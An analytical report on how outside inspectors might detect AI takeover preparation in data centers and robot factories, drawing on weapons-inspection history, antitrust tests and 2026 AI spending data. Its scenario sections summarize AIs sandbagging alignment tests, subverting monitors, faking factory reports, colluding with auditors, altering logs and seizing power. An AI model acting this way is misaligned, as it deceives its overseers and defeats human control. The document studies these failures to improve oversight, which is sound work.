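The commission concluded in April 1995 that there was a high risk that Iraq had made biological weapons. On 1 July Iraq admitted producing the agents but denied putting them into weapons. Hussein Kamel, the general who had run much of the weapons effort, left Baghdad five weeks later, on 7 August, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995). His defection, which popular accounts often credit for the July admission, led to much fuller disclosures. On 17 August Iraq admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents, and three days later inspectors obtained a large cache of documents. They learned that Al Hakam had produced about 8,425 liters of anthrax and 6,000 liters of concentrated botulinum toxin in 1990 alone. A UN team blew the plant up in 1996.

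So the inspectors were right, although the plant they visited was by then making an insecticide. Several people later told the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, that Iraq had made the insecticide as a cover for the equipment and expertise. In 1986, weapons planners had also proposed attaching a real feed plant, the protein plant at Al Taji, to their program, according to the United Nations (2005).

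The same kind of bookkeeping later contributed to a serious mistake. Iraq had destroyed weapons and materials in 1991 without inspectors present, which made the quantities extremely hard to verify. Before the 2003 invasion, American and British officials treated the remaining gaps as signs of hidden weapons, but the Iraq Survey Group found no stocks of biological weapons. A gap in the accounts can come from secret production, but also from secret destruction or poor records. The 1988 purchase was much better evidence because its size, packaging and type pointed to a particular use.

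### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, nominally a civilian organization for vaccines, medicines and pesticides. Its institutes and factories did work on such products, but they also developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons, and some of the plants kept fermenters in reserve for war.

Western intelligence agencies could see laboratories and fermentation plants, but any large country needs those. Their best clue came from a military site outside the network. In 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected a leak from a military compound, while the Soviets blamed contaminated meat. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson at first thought the Soviet account plausible, but in 1994 a team he led showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip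 downwind of the compound.

Insiders exposed Biopreparat. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the program. American and British experts then visited four sites in January 1991. Their hosts denied everything, even though the visitors knew what to look for. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the program had existed, and in the same year Biopreparat's former deputy head, Ken Alibek, moved to the United States and described it in detail. The program was far larger than the West had suspected.

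Alibek had also taken part in a return visit to American sites in December 1991. By his own account he saw no sign of an offensive program, but officials in Moscow wanted a report saying there was one. An inspector can therefore judge a site correctly and still fail to change the minds of the people who sent him.

### Al-Shifa

On 20 August 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan, and killed a night watchman. Al-Qaeda had bombed two American embassies in East Africa two weeks earlier. American officials believed that the factory had links to Osama bin Laden and was involved in making the nerve agent VX. Their main physical evidence was a soil sample that an agent of the CIA had collected near the site. A laboratory reported that the sample contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make VX.

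Much of the case weakened within weeks. Officials had said they knew of no commercial products from the factory, but it made ordinary medicines and had a contract under a UN program to send veterinary drugs to Iraq. They also had not known that a Sudanese businessman, Salah Idris, had bought it five months earlier. Critics suggested that the laboratory had confused EMPTA with residue from a pesticide. Idris's lawyers hired an American chemist, Thomas Tullius, who found no trace of EMPTA in samples from the ruins. Idris paid for that test, so it is not neutral evidence, but the American government released his frozen assets in 1999 rather than defend the freeze in court.

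The inference was probably wrong, although nobody has conclusively disproved it. President Clinton and his senior advisers stood by it when they spoke to the 9/11 Commission, which reported in 2004 that no independent evidence had emerged to support it. The strike destroyed much of the evidence that could have settled the question. Demanding an inspection would have cost less and left the factory standing for a second sample, though it would also have warned the owners. The Americans had only one sample from one agent at Al-Shifa, and little idea how often such a test would give a false positive at a medicine factory, whereas the inspectors at Al Hakam had four years and several independent kinds of evidence.

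### Chinese-run ports

Commercial ports are the case closest to the AI buildout, because their builders had good business reasons and the ports also serve a military purpose. In a 2022 article in *International Security*, Isaac Kardon and Wendy Leutert examined which Chinese companies own or operate foreign port terminals and how the Chinese navy could use them. Container traffic is enough to explain the investments, but the companies can also supply and repair naval ships, and they learn what passes through the ports.

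Kardon and Leutert concluded that the port network gives China's military real help with logistics and intelligence in peacetime, but much less in war. A port abroad remains subject to the laws of its host country, which could close it to warships, and a commercial pier lacks the defenses and munitions of a naval base. In Djibouti, the Chinese navy resupplied its ships at a commercial port for years before China opened its first overseas military base next to another port there in 2017.

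These ports are both commercial and useful to the navy, so classifying them as only one or the other would be wrong. No discovery could settle their purpose the way the admissions settled Al Hakam's. Kardon and Leutert made progress by asking what the Chinese state could do with a port and who could stop it.

### Where data centers and automated factories fall

Large data centers and robot factories are easy to see, but their purpose is hard to judge. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey 2024) applies Vaynman and Volpe's scales to foundation models, the large AI models that people adapt to many tasks. GPT here means general-purpose technology. Hickey, who worked at OpenAI, argues that states must tell civilian from military use before Jervis's question about attack and defense arises, since nobody can say whether a stock of chips is offensive or defensive.

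According to Hickey, an outsider would have to find the computing power, establish that it runs foundation models, tell training from everyday use, and then tell civilian purposes from military ones. Satellites and sensors can help with the early steps, because training a leading model uses enormous amounts of electricity and cooling water and gives off a lot of heat. The last step is much harder, because military research and the analysis of surveillance images could run on the same chips as a chatbot. Battlefield equipment will probably use older, sturdier chips, so a hall full of the newest ones does not suggest weapons. Hickey rates the distinguishability of computing power as low to medium, above training data (low) and algorithms (very low).

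Specialized weapons are easier to judge because their limits show what they are for. Hickey gives the example of an American missile-defense system that could stop short- and medium-range missiles but not Russia's long-range ones, which helped persuade Moscow that the system was aimed at Iran. A welding arm bolted to a car line is limited in a similar way, but factories would become harder to judge if humanoid robots that can learn any job replaced specialized machines. If Lee is right that cheap specialized machines will keep doing most of the work, inspectors will have more evidence of what a factory is for.

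Takeover preparation would be even harder to recognize than a secret weapons program. Retooling a car plant to make tanks takes time and leaves traces, but an AI that wanted to use a robot factory against its owners might only have to give the machines different instructions. The construction methods and suppliers would also be the same as for a commercial factory. That leaves mainly one of Vaynman and Volpe's four guides, deployment, meaning how people run the site, including who can enter it and who can stop the machines.

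Data centers are also highly integrated, because one cluster may serve research, commercial products, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. CISAC's *Dual Use Deception* (2024), which summarizes a talk at Stanford, reports that Vaynman and Volpe themselves put foundation models in the dead zone. Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) argues that large training clusters are more promising than biotechnology because they need so much power and so many chips from a concentrated supply chain. But an inspector who checked the size of one training run could learn which sites do secret work and how a leading company organizes its research.

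Daley, an AI specialist at Western University in Canada, considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare very large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. Fear of spying would lead each country to restrict what it showed, leaving the other unsure whether it was cheating. Opponents of the agreement would use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which would increase the fear of spying. Better analysis might not help, because software that can spot an undeclared run can also work out a rival's development schedule from harmless-looking logs.

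Daley's historical example is the nuclear test ban. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Instruments could not settle the right number either, since it depended on how much doubt each government would accept. That year's treaty did not cover underground tests. Daley recommends monitoring that would reveal whether a company had complied and as little else as possible, but he says it is still conjecture whether this can work against a determined state. His feedback loop is also an argument from analogy, because no such agreement exists to test it.

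Arms control may still be possible in the dead zone. Civilian industry uses chemicals everywhere, and companies feared for their trade secrets, yet states agreed to inspections under the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to the narrow role of chemical weapons in armed forces. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Washington think tank CNAS, considers a ban on all military AI infeasible but sees some hope for narrow rules that draw a clear line. Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what they have, but concede that violations would then be discovered only after the damage. That might be acceptable for a cyberattack, but not for an irreversible takeover.

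### When the owner is sincere

Inspectors in all these cases suspected a human organization with known rivals. Iraq had used chemical weapons and lost a war, and the Security Council had ordered it to disarm, so UNSCOM had good reason to suspect it before examining any of its growth medium. Nobody has comparable grounds for suspecting a particular data center.

Much of the most damaging evidence against Iraq came from its efforts to hide things, including the false import papers and the invented hospital records. UN inspectors accused its government of "systematic concealment, denial and masking" (United Nations, 1997). In steered construction, the suspect would be the company's AI adviser, and the owner might be sincere. A sincere company would have little reason to hide anything, so inspectors would lose that kind of evidence.

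UNSCOM also knew what a biological weapon required. It could ask why Iraq had tried to order virulent strains of anthrax, or why it needed a dryer that produced particles of 1 to 10 microns, a size that suits a weapon but not an insecticide. Takeover preparation may need only ordinary purchases, which would leave an inspector with no such items to ask about. Defectors like Pasechnik and Alibek would also be scarcer, because the plant's staff might not know of anything to reveal.

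A sincere owner also makes an inspector's job easier. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviets would use nuclear inspections for industrial espionage, but they also saw that inspections would let Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb, which made an attack less likely. A company has even more reason to welcome an inspection if the suspect is its own AI adviser, since the company could be among the first victims of a takeover. It would still want to protect its trade secrets from competitors, but it could show inspectors the kind of internal records that Iraq would have hidden.

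An AI that runs a plant may have written the records that inspectors check. If it manages purchasing, it may also produce the forecasts that justify each order and draft the answers that managers give to inspectors. UNSCOM could challenge Iraq's account partly because foreign suppliers and their governments held information that Iraq could not alter. Inspectors at an AI-run plant would need similarly independent evidence, such as suppliers' invoices and the grid operator's meter readings, and would have to collect it without relying on the AI.

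## What takeover scenarios say an observer would see

Inspectors eventually learned what Al Hakam and Biopreparat were for, but there is no confirmed case of takeover preparation to study. The nearest substitute is fictional scenarios written as forecasts, in which several researchers have described how AI systems might take control. Some of these scenarios describe factories, money and workers in enough detail that a reader can ask what an outsider would have noticed, and when.

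### The race ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed scenario. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, and has two endings that depend on the result of one vote.

In September 2027, OpenBrain's researchers begin to suspect, correctly, that their newest system, Agent-4, is misaligned. When they add random noise to copies of it, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, which are research tasks on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. This suggests that Agent-4 has been deliberately doing those tasks badly. Probes that read its internal activity also show it thinking about deception and takeover when its work gives it no reason to. But the probes are prone to false alarms, and DeepCent is only two months behind. A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the press,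 and the government sets up an oversight committee with the company. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but don't change its goals.

The best evidence of the AI's purpose therefore appears before any robot factory goes up, and it comes from tests on the AI.

Construction starts in 2028, after Agent-4 has designed a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to it. Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and DeepCent's AI tells Beijing the same about the United States. Both governments create special economic zones, where they waive the usual regulations and an AI acts as central planner. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs to AI build the factories for very high pay, while Agent-5 instructs them through phones and augmented-reality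 glasses. Some of the new capacity makes consumer goods or weapons, but most of it makes more capacity. By the end of the year the zones are producing a million robots a month.

An outsider who checked ownership would see private investors getting rich. Dual-use capacity would be in the open, since both governments want weapons, and the arms race would explain the demand. Even the number of robots might not look strange, because Musk already has a long-term target of ten million Optimus robots a year, or about 830,000 a month.

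An observer would learn more from who controls operations. Everyone knows that an AI plans the zones. It still needs officials' permission for major decisions but almost always gets it, and an outsider with access to the records could count the refusals. It would be harder to discover that Agent-5 has subverted the systems that monitor it. In December 2027 it puts off an open coup because people could probably still "pull the plug". An inspector who tested the shutdown procedure that month would not have learned Agent-5's goals, but would have found that there was still time to act.

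One later development looks suspicious. In 2029 the two countries agree to end the arms buildup that officially justified the zones, but the zones still fill up and new ones open around the world. Chamberlain asked what Germany's additional arms were for, and an observer could ask the same about the additional factories. The official answer is now peaceful growth and space exploration. By this time everyone knows that people would lose a fight with the AIs, and in mid-2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with biological weapons.

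### The same factories under an aligned AI

In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers isolate copies of Agent-4 and ask each the same questions about its past research. Because the copies can't agree on a story, they contradict each other, which gives OpenBrain enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. The company then trains new systems that reason in readable English, and these lead to Safer-4, a superhuman AI that is aligned.

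The United States builds the special economic zones anyway. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that converting a tenth of America's car factories could yield 100,000 robots a month. They project a million robots of all kinds a month by mid-2028, about half a year earlier than in the race ending. AIs watch factory workers through cameras and tell them how to install each part. The Pentagon gets the first robots. In this ending, too, the factories keep multiplying after a peace treaty, so an observer could not have used continued construction to tell which ending they were in.

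China builds zones at the same time, and its AI, DeepCent-2, is misaligned. The scenario therefore uses the same sentences to describe factories under an aligned AI and factories under a misaligned one. American diplomats suspect DeepCent-2 and suggest tests. Chinese officials have older AI models run them, and the results are clean. The Americans then ask how long DeepCent-2 has been in charge of security at the data centers, a question about operating control. The American side confirms its suspicion only when DeepCent-2 secretly offers Safer-4 a deal and admits that it does not care about China.

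The resemblance between the zones was a choice made in writing the scenario, not a finding. The second ending starts from the same premises as the first and reuses some of its wording about the economic boom. The resemblance does not seem intended to make a point about factories. It reflects an expectation that governments in an arms race would build the same things whether or not their AI was trustworthy.

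One takeover scenario also gives a human reason for a site that might otherwise look like an AI's stronghold. In 2026 the Chinese government puts a huge data center at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with secure housing for researchers, and by August 2027 the site has more than half of China's computing power for AI. An AI trying to avoid being switched off might want such a site, but in the scenario Chinese officials choose it to catch up with the Americans and keep them out.

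### How fast robots could multiply

Rapid growth may not be a better clue, even though few industries double in size every year. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the zones would double every year even without outside help, and faster while they could trade with the human economy. Forethought reaches a similar figure in what it calls a rough research note, without assuming that any AI is misaligned.

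Forethought describes an industrial explosion in three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers. Better direction might double what each worker produces, and better management might triple what firms produce. Moving office workers into manual jobs could double output again, and Forethought rounds the total to a tenfold increase. An outsider would see this stage as a boom with plenty of work for people. In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. In the third, the nanotechnology stage, tiny machines do the building.

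Two rough calculations suggest that the number of robots would at first double in about a year. The first is based on how quickly factories could make more factories. American manufacturing produces about $2.6 of value a year for every $5.4 of buildings and equipment, so if everything it made became new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Forethought thinks superhuman management could make this two to four times faster, and estimates a doubling time of a year or less.

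The other calculation estimates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at twice the usual pace could do the work of six people, worth $240,000 a year, so if it cost $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. Forethought lengthens this to between one and two years because the robots would need new factories, and building those quickly is expensive. It then shortens the estimate to about a year because AI could cheaply do the mental work that is now part of a robot's price. For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

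These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of several. The factory calculation assumes that owners put all output into expansion, and if half went to customers, two years would become four. Much of American manufacturing makes food, fuel and medicines, in plants that could not simply switch to making machine tools. *AI 2027* makes a similar argument using Tesla's Shanghai factory, which produces about 1.5 million tons of cars a year and probably weighs less than a million tons itself. But cars can't build a car factory, so the comparison leaves out most of the difficult equipment.

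If the estimates are roughly right, fast growth would be weak evidence of motive, because owners would have reason to expand as fast as possible whatever their AI's goals were. Forethought expects cheap robot labor to relieve hunger and to offer everyone comforts that only the very rich have now. It also expects rival states to compete for the weapons that robots could build, since the leader might gain a decisive military advantage. Kokotajlo made a similar argument in a September 2025 interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez. He expects the owner of a superintelligent AI to buy or partner with car factories and, at first, to pay millions of people to work in its zones.

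How long inspectors would have depends more on the doubling time. A million robots that doubled every year would become a billion in ten years. Forethought expects growth to speed up with experience. If the doubling time halved after every three doublings, the same increase would take about five and a half years.

### Factories whose reports look good

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wrote a story in 2021 in which no AI plots a takeover until late on. AI systems design and finance factories and build them with robots. People can't understand the designs, so they judge the factories by profits and products. Some systems learn to fake the results. One factory colludes with its auditors to report fake revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as messages from it report that all is well.

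People respond sensibly, with more cameras, audits of the auditors and penalties for fraud that comes to light later. These measures work, but they also train the machines to make sure nothing ever looks wrong. Before long, most automated factories are making parts for other automated factories, many of them in places where few people used to live. Inspectors can take a plant apart and trace a component through the supply chain without learning what it is for. Some AI auditors always report that all is well, while the more suspicious ones always report a problem they can't explain. Finally the machines corrupt or destroy the sensors, which no report mentions.

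In the recorded talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano says one reason people might understand so little is that AI could also take over the work of deploying AI systems. Someone who deploys an AI system today often has to understand the job it will do quite well. If AI did the deploying instead, nobody at the company would ever have known how the plant worked.

An observer in Christiano's story would have seen real warnings in the early frauds, but the fixes would have seemed to work. Inspectors at Al Hakam could compare Iraq's account with the records of foreign suppliers, but in the story, AI systems that have learned to avoid bad news also keep the suppliers' records. Christiano did not offer the story as his best forecast, since he assumed that alignment would be harder than he expected and that society would handle AI more competently than he expected.

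Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, had published a related story shortly before, in which companies adopt software that manages staff and makes deals, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. Automated firms in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing come to trade mostly with each other, until this "production web" needs nothing from anyone else. Banks are too slow for these firms, so they switch to digital currencies, and auditors can no longer trace their transactions. Consumers enjoy very cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove harm in court. By the time people are sure that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, it is too late to stop them.

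In Critch's story, trade records could show a group of companies that bought little from anyone else, and regulators would notice when payments left the banking system. A closed group of suppliers would be a sign that the companies were approaching self-sufficiency in Cotra's sense, but not that anyone intended this, because each company would have joined the group to save money.

### Losing control without a plot

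Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control permanently even if no AI systems coordinated to seize it. They think the economy serves people largely because it depends on their work and spending. Workers receive about 60 percent of American GDP, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of it, so companies have to make what people want. If AI systems did the work better, a company that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to one that did not.

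Companies would have other reasons to replace human workers with AI. A company can copy an AI worker for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Taxes and labor laws that apply to human workers hardly apply to AI systems. People might also stop training for jobs they expected to disappear, which would make companies turn to AI sooner. Wages would fall as a share of the economy, and households would have less influence over what companies made.

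In the milder version, people still live well on investments or government payments. GDP grows quickly, but almost all economic activity eventually serves AI operations, including vast computing infrastructure for goals unrelated to people. In the harsher version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich.

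In a gradual loss of control, the construction would be purely commercial, and an inspector would find no hidden purpose behind it. Owners who said they were automating to stay competitive would be telling the truth. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes this scenario as unintentional, with many agents and no single defining event. The outcome could still be as bad as a takeover.

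Published statistics would be more useful than inspections here. If labor's share of income and households' share of spending both kept falling, people would be losing economic influence regardless of what any AI intended. The argument depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress.

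### The scenarios compared

| Scenario | Owner | Controller | Stated reason | What an observer could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, race ending | Private investors, with state backing | Misaligned AI; officials approve its plans | Arms race, later peaceful growth | Suspicious test results before construction; officials who almost never refuse the AI |
| Slowdown ending, American zones | Private investors, with state backing | Aligned AI under a committee | Arms race, later peaceful growth | The same kind of factories |
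| Slowdown ending, Chinese zones | Chinese state and companies | Misaligned AI that officials trust | Arms race, later peaceful growth | The same kind of factories; the AI guards the data centers where officials test it |
| Christiano's story | Shareholders | Many misaligned AI systems | Profit and defense | Early frauds; parts whose use nobody can explain |
| Critch's production web | Shareholders | Automated management | Cheaper goods | Firms that trade mostly with each other, in currencies auditors can't follow |
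| Kulveit and colleagues | People, perhaps later AI systems | Competing firms' AI systems | Staying competitive | Falling shares of income for workers and of spending by households |
| Forethought | Companies and states | AI systems, with no assumption about their goals | Cheap labor and military advantage | Robots doubling in about a year |

The owners and their reasons are nearly the same in the good outcomes and the bad ones. The controllers differ, but an outsider would find it hard to learn whether an AI in control was aligned. Most of the entries in the last column would show how much influence people had lost, which is useful to know but wouldn't reveal the purpose of the construction.

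### How much a scenario can show

A scenario can show that a sequence of events is conceivable and consistent, but not that it is likely, and each added detail makes the exact story less probable. Kokotajlo and colleagues admit this, comparing the task of predicting the strategy of AI systems smarter than people to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They also think it "very plausible" that nobody would have caught Agent-4. The warnings in OpenBrain's laboratory are the best evidence in the story, and they are there because the writers chose to include them.

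Scenario writers also decide how people respond to the evidence. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a variant from Kokotajlo's own AI Futures Project, gives OpenBrain two strong American rivals and the United States a somewhat more competent government. An AI removes a safety check from a hospital's medication software, and four patients die. Its logs show that it knew the risk, and Congress then requires AI companies to submit their models for testing. Later a rival company's AI examines Agent-4, which has already altered its own logs, and the results are ambiguous. The President orders a shutdown anyway, because Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned. But by then Agent-4 has let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. People in this version act on evidence much like what the committee dismissed in the race ending.

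Outside critics have questioned how fast events move in *AI 2027* and how passive its humans are. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2025 essay that AI will spread through the economy over decades because organizations and rules change slowly. If so, no zone will go from making no robots to making a million a month within a year. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected the same year that the leading AI's powers grow rapidly in the scenario while everyone else's defenses barely improve. He noted that the scenario includes cures for most diseases by 2029 and argued that a world with such medicine should be much better at surviving a biological attack.

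Kokotajlo's own median forecast for superintelligence was 2027 when the scenario first appeared. By his interview with Rodriguez it was 2029, and he saw a 10 to 20 percent chance of a long plateau. The AI Futures Project says that 2027 was the team's single most likely year for superhuman AI at publication, but is not its median forecast. The project thinks the scenario depends less on the starting date than on how quickly AI improves once it can do AI research.

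A slower pace would give inspectors more time, and companies would replace their AI models more often before the factories were finished. But the factories would be no easier to tell apart. Buterin's objection could matter more to an inspector, because people who had their own capable AI systems, and good reason to trust them, could check construction plans that no human could follow.

Five stories in which the factories look ordinary are also much weaker evidence than five independent observations would be. Writers of takeover stories mostly describe attempts that succeed, so they seldom include an AI that gives itself away by ordering too many robots. And they read each other's work. Christiano posted his story after reading Critch's, and *AI 2027* endorses Forethought's account of industrial growth.

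A better test would be an exercise with two teams. One team would alter a realistic factory plan to serve a hidden goal, the other would try to distinguish it from an honest plan, and the organizers would count how often the second team was right.

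## Unexplained demand in spending and computing use

Companies publish accounts, so outsiders can compare what a company spends with what it sells. Spending that makes no business sense might point to some other purpose. Competition lawyers have argued about a similar inference for decades. A dominant company that cuts its prices may be competing hard or trying to ruin a rival, and outsiders see the same price cut either way.

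### How competition lawyers infer a motive

American law lets a company win a monopoly with a better product but not by shutting out its rivals. The economist Gregory Werden (2006) favors a "no economic sense" test for telling the two apart. Under this test, a court condemns a move only if it would have made no business sense without the prospect of eliminating competition.

The profit-sacrifice test is stricter, as the U.S. Department of Justice's 2008 report *Competition And Monopoly* explains. Under it, a court compares the short-run profit from the move with the profit from alternatives open to the company that would have hurt competition less. If the company gave up profit, it may have done so to gain a monopoly that would repay the loss later. Under a common version of the no-economic-sense test, the move passes if it earned anything apart from its effect on rivals.

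A strict profit-sacrifice test could lead courts to condemn ordinary business, because almost every large investment, including a new factory, gives up money now in the hope of taking customers from competitors later. Under the lenient test, a move that did enormous harm to competition would pass if it earned even one dollar apart from its effect on rivals.

A company can also shut out rivals cheaply. In *Exclusionary Conduct, Effect on Consumers, and the Flawed Profit-Sacrifice Standard*, the economist Steven Salop (2006) points out that a company can often raise its rivals' costs without losing money itself, so a court looking for sacrificed profit would find none. He adds that if courts judged every tactic by whether a company's prices covered its costs, burning down a rival's factory would be legal as long as the arsonist's fee was modest. Salop thinks a sacrificed profit can be useful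 evidence of purpose but makes a poor sole standard. The Justice Department also thought that the no-economic-sense test would sometimes help but should not be the only test. It withdrew the whole report in 2009, after a change of administration.

### Would anyone build this for money alone?

An inspector could ask whether the builders of an AI facility would still want it if they placed no value on the power to act without anyone being able to stop them. A data center passes this test if its owners could reasonably expect sales to cover its costs.

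An inspector would learn more by testing each part of a project separately than by testing the project as a whole. Suppose a company could build a plant with 1,000 robots for $100 million and expect it to bring in $130 million, or build one with 1,500 robots for $150 million and expect $155 million. The larger plant would still make money, so it would pass a test of the whole project. The extra 500 robots would cost $50 million and bring in only $25 million, and an inspector could ask who recommended them. However, the Justice Department warned that people can always think of a more profitable alternative in hindsight, and that the company may not have known about it.

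The inspector also has to judge a project by what its builder could have known at the time. A plant that loses money because of a recession its builder could not have foreseen is not a sacrifice. This judgment is difficult in steered construction, because the company may have relied on the AI for its sales forecasts. An AI that wanted the extra 500 robots could forecast $60 million in sales from them, and the managers would sincerely believe the larger plant made business sense. The inspector would need an independent forecast.

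People also value control. A government might subsidize a chip plant at a loss so that a rival state can't cut off its supply. A company might buy land and grid connections years early to keep them from a competitor. Both would fail the test with no AI involved. Failure is evidence that somebody paid for control, but the inspector would still have to find out who.

Passing the test is also weak evidence that an AI is not preparing a takeover. Like Salop's arsonist, it might get what it wanted cheaply, perhaps through a small change to the control software, and the accounts would show no loss.

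### What companies spent and earned in 2026

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital projects between July and September 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. The four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, and Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars is likely in 2027. Google alone has promised suppliers $924 billion in future purchases.

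The three companies other than Microsoft are now spending more cash than their businesses bring in. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays *Financial Times* reporting in Russian, puts their combined free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, at minus $45.2 billion for the quarter, compared with plus $36.4 billion a year earlier. Its total for all four companies' spending is $207 billion, about $3 billion below Fitzgerald's. Nearly all the difference is at Amazon, where Fitzgerald includes equipment on finance leases.

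A rough calculation suggests that sales could justify the spending. About 65 percent of Google's recent technical spending went on servers and networking equipment, which usually last six years, and the rest on data centers. If all four companies spend in these proportions and the buildings last 20 years, the assets bought with a year's spending of $730 billion lose about $90 billion in value each year. Customers have to cover this, along with electricity, staff and some profit. Amazon's cloud business took in $46 billion in the quarter, up 39 percent, or about $13 billion, from a year earlier. At that pace, this one business would add about $52 billion in sales over a full year, though not all of that is for AI. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled and Microsoft's grew 48 percent, according to Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*.

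Other products do not yet cover their costs. Meta told investors that its AI model Muse takes a great deal of computing to run and that it expects to make the model more than ten times cheaper within a year. Meta is probably losing money to win users, as young technology businesses usually do, although Muse would be suspicious under a strict profit-sacrifice test.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its accounts in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Between April and June it took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Tully counts $630 billion in seven infrastructure contracts, and Anthropic must pay about 70 percent of that whether or not it uses the capacity. *Is there an AI bubble?* (Francis, 2026) gives a wider count of purchase commitments and leases, totaling $895 billion by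 November, and compares it with revenue of $17 billion in the latest quarter. At that rate the commitments equal about 13 years of sales, so they make sense only if sales grow a great deal. Anthropic's first-half revenue was 14 times what it had been a year earlier, which makes the commitments look less strange.

Demand can also be unexplained across the whole industry. Francis reports an estimate by the consulting firm Bain that the buildout needs a $6 trillion annual market for AI by 2031, while today's uses would reach $1.2–1.8 trillion. If Bain is right, products that hardly exist yet would have to supply 70 to 80 percent of the revenue. This gap meets the definition of unexplained demand because no known product accounts for it, but it can't identify a suspicious builder because it covers the whole industry.

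Idle capacity might be more telling, but companies seldom publish how busy their chips are. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October that "we still have demand that exceeds supply." She has an interest in reassuring investors, but Microsoft's strong cloud sales support her claim. Idle chips would not prove much anyway. In a November 2025 podcast interview, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he might have chips in inventory that he couldn't plug in because there weren't enough buildings with power. An inspector who didn't know this might have mistaken those chips for a hidden reserve.

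### Suppliers who finance their customers

Even if an inspector finds a paying customer for every chip, the demand may not be independent, because some customers are paying with their suppliers' money. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company and the AI company spends it on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales, even though no outside buyer has paid for anything.

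The International Monetary Fund examined 14 such circular deals in October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *As Jensen Huang leaves Nvidia, what really is the threat*. The deals included about $300 billion in equity investment, $650 billion in debt and about $1.4 trillion in promised future purchases. Nvidia, which makes most of the leading AI chips, has also guaranteed up to $105 billion in rent and power payments for data centers that SB Energy is developing for an OpenAI affiliate. The data centers will hold Nvidia's own systems. Francis estimates that Nvidia's shareholdings in its customers were worth $99 billion in July 2026, up from about $7 billion a year earlier. Early reports can overstate these deals. For example, the OpenAI guarantee was first reported as $600 billion in financing.

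An inspector could follow the money spent on AI until it reached somebody who used the product and had not borrowed from its seller. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) describes Amazon and Google as investors in Anthropic that also sell it computing power and compete with it. But Anthropic also has nearly 12,000 customers that spend at least $100,000 a year, including about 250 that spend $10 million or more. Most of these are presumably ordinary organizations that want software written or office work done. If the money kept returning to the same few companies, as in Critch's production web, that would be a reason to look more closely, though a financial bubble would explain it just as well.

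### Railways and optical fiber

People have many times built far more than anyone needed without any influence from AI. In 1846, at the height of Britain's railway mania, Parliament passed more than 250 acts for new railways, but companies never built about a third of the track it authorized. After the panic of 1893, railroads with about a quarter of the track in the United States were in receivership.

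Some railroads also created their own customers. Foroohar's *This is the problem with the circular AI economy* describes how railroad owners lent farmers money to buy land so that the farmers would have crops to ship. Some borrowers lost their land when crops failed. The track was still valuable in the long run. Foroohar cites research suggesting that without railroads, American farmland would have been worth over 60 percent less in 1890.

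The telecom companies of the 1990s are a closer parallel to the AI buildout, because a false statistic helped persuade them to build. Industry executives often said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would mean growth of about 2,000-fold in three years. The researchers Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko found that it was doubling about once a year, which would mean eightfold growth. Companies laid cable for the faster rate, and by 2002, according to the research firm TeleGeography, less than 3 percent of the fiber they had laid in the United States was in use.

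Much of the fiber went unused because digging a trench costs more than the glass, so a company that is already digging lays many more strands than it needs. Companies have a similar reason to secure extra land and grid connections for data centers, which take years to arrange and keep their value. They have less reason to buy extra chips, which are expensive and lose value quickly. A hall of idle chips is therefore better evidence of something odd than an empty field with a large power line, although Nadella's explanation would still have to be ruled out.

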